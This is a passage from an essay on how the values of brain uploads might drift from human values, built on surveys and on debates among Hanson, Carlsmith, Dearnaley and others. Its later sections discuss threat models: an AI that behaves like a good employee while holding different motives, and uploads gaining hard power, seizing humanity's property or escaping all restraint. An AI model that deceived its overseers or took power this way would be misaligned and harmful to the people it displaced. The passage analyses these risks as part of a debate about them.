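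Hanson adds that even evolution has mostly left the brain's old, complex systems alone and wrapped new parts around them. He expects people to do much the same at first, so humans with powerful artificial additions would still have basically the same motives. He also suspects that employers would have little need for crude editing, because human values already vary enough for them to find willing workers. While this lasted, uploads might be unusual people, but their values would probably stay within the human range.

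Ignorance of how the brain works protects unevenly, though. It would do little to stop people from tinkering at random with thousands of copies, and it would leave cautious editors unable to predict what their own edits would do.

Hanson thought the upload era would end once people could modify brains substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of minds, and he found it very hard to see beyond that point. Uploads might bring that point closer by making brains easier to study. A neuroscientist can't record every neuron in a living person, but could pause an upload, read the state of any simulated cell, change it, and run the same second again to see what difference it made. If some of the first uploads were neuroscientists running at 1,000 times human speed, they might soon work out how the brain works.

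## Would biological humans drift as far, and would the difference matter?

Long lives, competition and editing could all move uploads away from the values people have today. But biological humans' values will change too. As with a single upload and its original, the fair comparison is with the values biological humans would have held by the same date if nobody had uploaded.

Even if humans changed just as much as uploads, the two groups need not end up alike. If each moved 10 units from today's values on some hypothetical scale, they would have the same values if they moved in the same direction and be 20 units apart if they moved in opposite directions. If the directions were unrelated, the distance would be about √(10² + 10²), or 14 units, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The argument that humans would have changed just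 as much is therefore an answer to the objection that uploads change too much, but it doesn't show that humans and uploads would get along.

### How much human values have moved

Since 1981, researchers on the World Values Survey have asked people around the world many of the same questions. King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) reports the results for Britain. People rated how justifiable various acts were, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and the table shows the share who answered 8 or more.

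| Act | 1981 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 12% | 66% |
| Divorce | 18% | 64% |
| Abortion | 14% | 48% |
| Euthanasia | 20% | 47% |
| Suicide | 6% | 19% |
| Prostitution | 7% | 17% |
| Cheating on taxes | 7% | 1% |

British people have changed their views on sex, marriage and death a great deal, but their views on cheating very little. Acceptance of casual sex rose from 10% in 1999 to 42% in 2022. In 1981, only 2% of people thought it justifiable to dodge a fare on public transport. That figure has hardly changed since, and neither have views on bribery.

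Much of this change happened within people's lifetimes. Among the generation born before the Second World War, the share who thought homosexuality justifiable rose from 7% to 44%. Those still alive in 2022 were the youngest of that generation and may have been more liberal to begin with, but that seems unlikely to explain a sixfold rise.

It is less clear how much of the change was in values rather than beliefs. One person might stop believing that gay couples harm children after getting to know some, and another might stop thinking that chastity is good in itself. Only the second has changed a value, but both would give the same new answer to the survey, so the figures probably overstate how far values moved. But a survey of uploads would have the same defect, so comparing their answers with those of biological humans would still be reasonable.

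Everyday manners have also changed unevenly. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms for ordinary situations, such as how to behave in an office or a park. People were more permissive overall than in data from twenty years earlier, but less permissive about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. They seem to weigh familiar concerns differently now, and the results don't suggest that any concern vanished or that a new one appeared.

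Some countries change far faster than others. The preprint *Cultural Churn* compares answers from 71 countries between 1989 and 2022, using an index modelled on one from genetics that estimates the share of variation in people's answers that lies between two surveys of the same country rather than among the people in each survey. *Supporting Information for Cultural Churn* gives an average of 0.4% for Canada, 1.4% for the United States, 7.5% for Egypt and 8.4% for Rwanda. The Canadian and Rwandan figures each come from a single pair of surveys, but Egypt scored high in all three of its comparisons.

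In the fastest-changing countries, average values shifted as much in a few years as they differed from one country to another. But more than 90% of the variation was among people answering the same survey, so a randomly chosen Rwandan probably differed more from their neighbours than the average Rwandan did from the average Rwandan a few years earlier.

Among 71 countries, those that were developing quickly tended to change most. If that correlation extends to economies of uploads, which might grow much faster than any human economy, uploads' cultures could be very unstable, but this is a big extrapolation.

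### Are human cultures growing apart?

If human cultures are themselves moving apart, uploads could be close to some humans and far from others.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to 40 questions between 1981 and 2022. They put each country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how widely the averages were spread. The countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on whether prostitution is, 61% on whether euthanasia is, and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, puts the increase across all 40 questions at 28%.

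For example, the share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in its latest. In Pakistan, the share rose from 32% to 49%.

Jackson and Medvedev found the same pattern in a fixed group of 33 countries, so the trend isn't just a result of the survey adding countries over the years. They also found that the divergence has slowed and that neighbouring countries have become more alike.

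Other research seems to point the other way. *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* found that 18 countries had shifted overall towards the traits of rich Western societies between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. According to LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna studied nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries and found that, in 70% of the countries, people with more education had values significantly closer to American ones.

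These findings can all be true, because countries can move in the same direction at different speeds. Between about 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality on the 0 to 1 scale rose from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada. Hong Kong moved closer to Canada's 2000 level, but the gap between the two grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

Talhelm suggests that modernisation sometimes makes people less alike, because money and technology let them act on differences they already had. He cites the historian Fernand Braudel, who thought that poverty had kept medieval civilisations alike by leaving them few options. If this is right, wealthy uploads might develop the small differences they inherited from their originals' cultures into large ones, while Hanson's ems, who earn barely enough to run, might become more alike. But Talhelm offers his idea as a possibility, and he admits that it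 doesn't yet predict when differences will grow and when they will shrink.

### Hanson's case that drift is normal

Hanson thinks people hold digital minds to a standard that no human generation has met. He makes part of this case in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Cultural drift is his term for change in a culture's norms that selection between cultures does not steer.

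Hanson argues that norms about things like marriage improve mainly when whole cultures succeed or fail. A farmer can try a new seed in one field and the neighbours can copy it if it grows well, but a single family can't test a new marriage rule this way, because such rules work only if the neighbours follow them too. Centuries ago, poverty, disease and war eliminated cultures with harmful norms. Today cultures are less varied, change faster from within and face much less selection, so they can drift into harmful norms. Hanson suspects that falling birth rates are one result, though he calls his overall diagnosis plausible rather than obvious.

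He expects digital minds "made in our image" to get their norms from our culture, and sees no reason why they would naturally drift at a very different rate. People mostly dislike changing norms, yet they celebrate the activists who succeed in changing them. If digital minds inherit both tendencies, they should drift about as readily as we do.

They would do it sooner, though, because Hanson measures drift against economic growth instead of the calendar. The human economy currently doubles about every 15 years. If values change by the same amount with each doubling, faster growth compresses the change:

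| Time for the economy to double | Time to match a century of change at today's pace | Time to match the change in Britain from 1981 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 100 years | 41 years |
| 1 year | 6.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 3 months | 20 months | 8 months |
| 1 month | 7 months | Under 3 months |

Hanson concludes that we should accept change in digital minds if it is roughly the kind and amount that biological humans would have gone through without them, even if it happens much sooner. He also expects competition to put far more selection pressure on digital minds' cultures, which might cure cultural drift. In his view, that would be a reason to prefer digital minds to us.

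His estimate of the natural drift rate is weaker than it sounds, because he bases it on seeing no reason for a difference, and the British surveys suggest one. Acceptance of homosexuality rose by 54 percentage points in the whole population but by 37 in the pre-war generation, about two-thirds as much. The rest of the rise presumably came from younger people replacing older ones. A society of uploads that never died and seldom raised children would have less of that turnover, so its culture might drift more slowly per doubling than ours.

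Stronger selection has the opposite effect. As with Mary's hundred edits, a hundred one-unit steps in random directions would typically take a culture about ten units from where it began. A steady push of half a unit per step towards whatever values suit life as software would, by itself, move the culture 50 units. Two populations with the same rate of random drift can therefore end up at very different distances from where they started if selection pushes one harder.

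Such a push should weaken once uploads' values suited their circumstances, and selection would then keep those values stable. So Hanson may be right that selection would end aimless drift, but probably only after uploads' values had moved far from human norms, since values that suit a mind with no body or childhood needn't suit us.

He also warns that frightened humans might control digital minds so tightly that the minds could not form their own cultures. He thinks this would amount to slavery, would prolong everyone's cultural drift, and might end in a revolt that was bad for biological humans too.

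Hanson read Jackson and Medvedev's results as mildly good news, because the rest of the world had not followed the rich West. But he still thinks there is too little variety for selection to work on. In *World Value Drift*, also on Overcoming Bias, he adds that elites everywhere are probably closer to the Western trend and that other people tend to follow them eventually. White and Muthukrishna's finding about education gives some support to the claim that elites are closer to the trend.

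### Is there a core that doesn't change?

Hanson discussed these ideas in recorded conversations with the AI researcher Katja Grace, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases all three in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. They talked mostly about artificial intelligence, but much of the argument applies to uploads too.

Grace doubted that human values had changed as much as Hanson claimed. She thought the ways people pursue their values change a lot, but core values, such as wanting to experience happiness, change little. For example, she would not mind coming to enjoy different foods, but she would mind losing the wish to eat food she enjoyed.

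Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also denied that people know which of their goals are fundamental. Someone may want money in order to be liked, or want to be liked in order to make money, and often can't tell which. Values can also be described at increasingly general levels. A person might accept the loss of a particular song if people still liked hip hop, the loss of hip hop if they still liked music, and the loss of music if they still enjoyed something as complex and skilful. Hanson could find no principle for choosing which level to preserve.

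Something can still be lost even if there is no obvious stopping point. At the top of the ladder is something like "they still do things", which would be true of almost any mind. People can often recognise that a value is missing without being able to define it. Grace gave the example of a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger. She was sure such a world would lack what she cared about, though she couldn't say exactly what that was.

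The British figures fit Grace's view fairly well. Norms about sex changed enormously while norms about cheating barely changed, as one might expect if fairness were closer to the core of human values. But forty years is a short time to judge by, since slavery was respectable for much longer than that before norms changed.

If there is a core, it matters what keeps it stable. Grace suggested that humans might be grounded by being particular biological creatures, whereas an AI could have any values. A faithful upload is an awkward case for this argument because it has no biological body but does have a working copy of the brain.

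Mowshowitz also thought that something about biological humans had kept their changes within acceptable bounds. He said he would mostly be fine with a galaxy full of people who held the values of China in 2000 BC, though he would prefer his own. He expected an average ancient Greek or Egyptian to see a lot of good in the modern world after getting over the shock. Hanson said such a visitor might be upset that we have abandoned their gods, talk back to our elders, put romance before duty to family, and command and destroy nature. Mowshowitz replied that many of the old norms had practical purposes. People worshipped Apollo largely to get something in return, so a Greek who learned that the worship didn't work might happily give it up.

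Mowshowitz's claim is hard to test because we can't ask ancient Greeks about the modern world. History also covers only one kind of brain. If that brain's design kept human values within bounds, uploads should stay within them until somebody edits the design, but they would leave those bounds much sooner if the limits came from childhood, ageing and death. Hanson thinks even a world containing only ems would become strange, with no obvious limit to how strange.

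Hanson accused Mowshowitz of being stricter with AIs than with his own grandchildren. People favour their own side along many lines, such as family, nation or generation, and Hanson calls a side "fertile" if favouring it helps one's genes or ideas to spread. Favouring one's family does this, but favouring people on Earth over future settlers in space doesn't, since the settlers would be our descendants. He argues that favouring humans over digital minds isn't fertile either, because digital minds could carry on our ideas and institutions even without our genes.

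Mowshowitz defended his partiality. He worried that settlers might lose music and art, grow more powerful, and come back to dominate everyone else. His reply seems fair to me, since someone can reasonably care whether descendants love music as well as how many there are. Aaronson similarly said that evolution can't settle which loyalties a person ought to have.

### Gradual for whom?

Aaronson cared most about the speed of change. He thought people would accept even a very large eventual change if each generation differed from the last by 1%. A sudden replacement would be much worse, partly because those being replaced would have little chance to influence what came next. As an example, he said he shares few interests with his two-year-old self but identifies with that child through all the ages in between.

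If each generation kept 99% of the previous one's values, about half would remain after 69 generations (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). At 25 years per generation, that would take about 1,700 years. Uploads running at 1,000 times human speed would go through 69 generations in about 21 months.

The uploads would experience this change slowly enough to satisfy Aaronson, but biological humans would see half of the uploads' values replaced in less than two years. Hanson's answer to Aaronson, that each new version of an AI would differ only slightly from the last, is therefore more reassuring to digital minds than to biological humans.

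Aaronson suggested that Plato might be disoriented by the modern world at first but find it ordinary after ten years. Biological humans could not adjust to fast uploads this way, because by the time they had spent ten years getting used to one upload culture, it would have disappeared thousands of years earlier as the uploads experience time.

### Carlsmith's doubts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith splits Hanson's case into two claims, that digital minds will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people assume. He calls the first "under-argued". Hanson expects companies to train AIs to fit into a human economy, and Carlsmith thinks he concludes too quickly from this that the AIs will share human values. An AI could learn to behave like a good employee but have very different motives.

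This objection is much weaker against uploads, which resemble us because they are copied from human brains, some of them belonging to people who really did care about their colleagues. Carlsmith's other doubt applies fully to uploads. Hanson expects laws and social pressure to restrain digital minds as they restrain people, but Carlsmith questions whether they would still do so once digital minds had most of the hard power.

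Carlsmith finds the claim about future humans more interesting. Hanson often points out that we are glad the ancients didn't stop our values from developing. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. Even beings who loved causing suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented them. A better test is whether the ancient Greeks, after full reflection, would be glad that they hadn't made our values more Greek.

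Perhaps the ancient Greeks would come to accept our values if they reflected on them. If somebody could convince Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would regret having supported it. But Hanson argues that human values changed mostly because of competition, chance and new technology, and that reasoning did little. If he is right, the Greeks might reflect carefully and still be horrified by our values. Carlsmith asks why we should then accept as little control over future values as they had, if our own descendants would horrify us just as much.

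If biological humans were going to drift towards a future we would find worthless, that would be a reason to worry about both them and uploads, not to worry less about uploads. Carlsmith thinks it would call for more influence over the future, which he distinguishes from brainwashing. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who only wants paperclips, and somebody diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who has a conscience. Diverting the boulder doesn't brainwash Sally, because she never existed.

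Yet Carlsmith feels uneasy about controlling what later generations will value, and he credits Hanson with noticing something real, though he suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the Greeks would be. I find Carlsmith's reply logically convincing, since drift can be normal without being good. But Hanson's comparison still holds, because anyone who fears drift in uploads should be able to say how much they would accept from their own great-grandchildren.

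### Can losing one value lose nearly everything?

Whether a difference would be bad depends partly on how much each value matters without the others. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, meaning that a future that kept most human values but lacked one could be worth almost nothing. He has compared this to dialling a phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like your friend. In his best-known example, a mind that had every human value but never got bored might find the best experience available and repeat it for ever.

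Let *v₁* to *v₁₀* stand for how fully a future satisfies ten things people care about, each from 0 to 1. If they simply add up, the future's worth is

*V = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀) / 10*

A future that is perfect except for one missing component then scores 0.9. If each component is worthless without the others, the formula is closer to

*V = v₁ × v₂ × … × v₁₀*

and the same future scores 0. Small losses are also much worse under the second formula. If all ten components fall to 0.9, the sum gives 0.9 but the product gives only 0.35.

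Human values probably behave like a mixture of the two. If nobody in the future could feel anything, most people would think the other nine components were worth little, but a future without jokes would be sadder and surely not worthless. Mowshowitz's tolerance of ancient China suggests that changing the weights of familiar values does much less damage than deleting one. History and the surveys mostly show changes in weights.

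Unedited uploads would also differ mostly in how much weight they gave each component of human values, at least while their brains kept the human design. Edited uploads could lose a component altogether. How much this mattered would depend on how many of them lost it and how much power they had. A city can cope with one resident who never gets bored, but Yudkowsky's argument is most worrying when a single mind, or a million copies of it, decides what happens everywhere.

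Hanson expects less to disappear. As Lantz tells it, he thinks that love, laughter, anger and law exist because they do something useful, so some version of each should survive. People often object that they want the human versions of these. Hanson also told Mowshowitz that a vastly uniform future would disappoint him, so he doesn't think all outcomes are equally good.

Lantz adds a distinction that I think improves the debate. People who fear AI may worry less about where values eventually drift than about traps along the way that a civilisation can't get out of. He compares the traps to rocks in front of a canoe and the eventual values to distant shores. For uploads, a dictator editing everyone to be loyal would be a trap, while a gradual loss of interest in religion would be part of the long-term drift.

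### From 5 to 4.9

Most people who compare uploads' values with ours assume that biological humans will still be around to care. In 2016, Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the age of em, and an age of em in which humans go extinct within a year.

Hanson first said that his values had no bearing on his book, which was about facts. He then took the scale to cover the value of the entire future, and Caplan published Hanson's answers on Econlib. Hanson gave the future a 2 if humans never build any form of AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave it a 5 if civilisation reaches the age of em, and so has a decent chance of continuing beyond it, and a 4.9 if biological humans also go extinct a year later.

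Caplan was appalled. He wasn't at all worried that robots would wipe out mankind, but he thought that if they did, it would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that even infinitely many ems wouldn't make up for it. Hanson replied in the comments that a drop of 0.1 is a huge harm if the future as a whole is hugely valuable.

That is a good answer to the charge of indifference, but judged by these scores alone, a plan that kills all humans can still beat one that spares them if it is slightly more likely to succeed. Reaching the age of em with humans alive scores 5 and never building AI scores 2, and human extinction takes away only a thirtieth of that 3-point gain. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of reaching the age of em with humans alive, and otherwise AI is never built. Its expected score is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2, or 4.7. If a second plan is certain to kill all humans when it succeeds,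 its success scores 4.9, so it beats the first plan if its chance of success is just over 93%. Hanson didn't propose any such trade, and he could reject it because killing people is wrong whatever it achieves.

The two disagree most about the moral status of ems. Hanson accused Caplan of thinking that only creatures made of certain atoms can be conscious or matter morally. If ems feel nothing, Caplan is right, since a universe full of them would contain nobody to enjoy it. But someone who thinks ems are conscious could also side with Caplan, because eight billion people would still have lost their lives and whatever they had hoped for their children, and the happiness of strangers wouldn't compensate them for that.

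Hanson hopes that biological humans would live as the retirees of the em world, and that ems would hesitate to rob or kill them because both groups relied on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan pointed out on Econlib that a small risk in each generation of ems soon adds up. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, and about a hundred generations passed in one human year, the chance of it happening that year would be

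*1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39*

Over two such years it would be about 63%. Hanson replied that he had never meant to be that reassuring. The calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every generation, but a legal system that had survived fifty generations might well be safer in the next fifty. It could also be less safe, if biological humans owned a shrinking share of everything.

### Human values are not safe values

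Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, thinks it is dangerous to assume that an upload with unchanged values would be harmless. People who hope to make advanced AI safe often say it should be "aligned" with human values. Uploads would have human values, but humans are not aligned with one another. Stalin had human desires, and they did not help the people he ruled. Dearnaley notes that we need locks and police because having human values is not enough to keep people from harming one another.

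Wanting the things humans want is different from wanting other people to have them. Two brothers who both value security may each want the same house for himself. Dearnaley says that caring about somebody else's desires nearly as much as one's own is unusual enough to have a special name, love. A fully aligned mind, which he compares to an angel, would go further. It would want nothing for itself and would stay alive only to help others, which even very good parents don't manage.

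Digital advantages such as speed and copying could let a selfish upload outgrow everyone who might restrain it, as Mary might outgrow her group. Dearnaley imagines someone who uploads early and reaches an IQ of 1,000, then meets an upload with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. The early uploader and nearly all the other uploads would be at that upload's mercy. Torture and thought control would also be more effective in a virtual world.

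Dearnaley doubts that a tyrant would be content with a virtual palace and virtual servants, because dictators hardly ever retire, and they want power over real people, admiration from their rivals, and safety from the enemies they have made.

Dearnaley perhaps relies too heavily on dictators, who he concedes may be a biased sample. Most people given great power might be no worse than bossy. But his argument doesn't depend on most people being cruel. If uploads compete to improve themselves and the winner takes control, it matters who wins, and ruthless people may be more willing to take the risks that winning requires. Aaronson and Hanson disagreed about a similar question. Hanson said that someone moving to a foreign country should care more about whether its people obey the law than about whether they share the newcomer's values. Aaronson replied that a Jewish family thinking of returning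 to Europe in the 1930s would have been wise to look at the culture as well as the laws. Dearnaley would add that neither laws nor culture offers much protection against someone no court can restrain.

He proposes strict remedies, starting with a rule that a person who uploads keeps one vote, shared among all their copies, so nobody could win an election by copying themselves. Society would either forbid uploads from using most of their digital advantages or attach conditions, such as giving up mental privacy, accepting supervision by an aligned AI smarter than any upload, or agreeing to an edit that made them care more about others. He concludes that uploads would need aligned AI to ensure they behave well, so people who see uploading as a way to solve AI alignment have the order backwards.

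One reader replied that uploads might be easier to make safe than an unfamiliar artificial network, since neuroscientists know a lot about brains and could read and change every part of an emulated one. The reader admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on something like a person. Dearnaley expects editing uploads to be harder than aligning an AI, because somebody would also have to persuade every upload to accept the edit. If the editing worked, the uploads would be safe because they no longer had ordinary human values.
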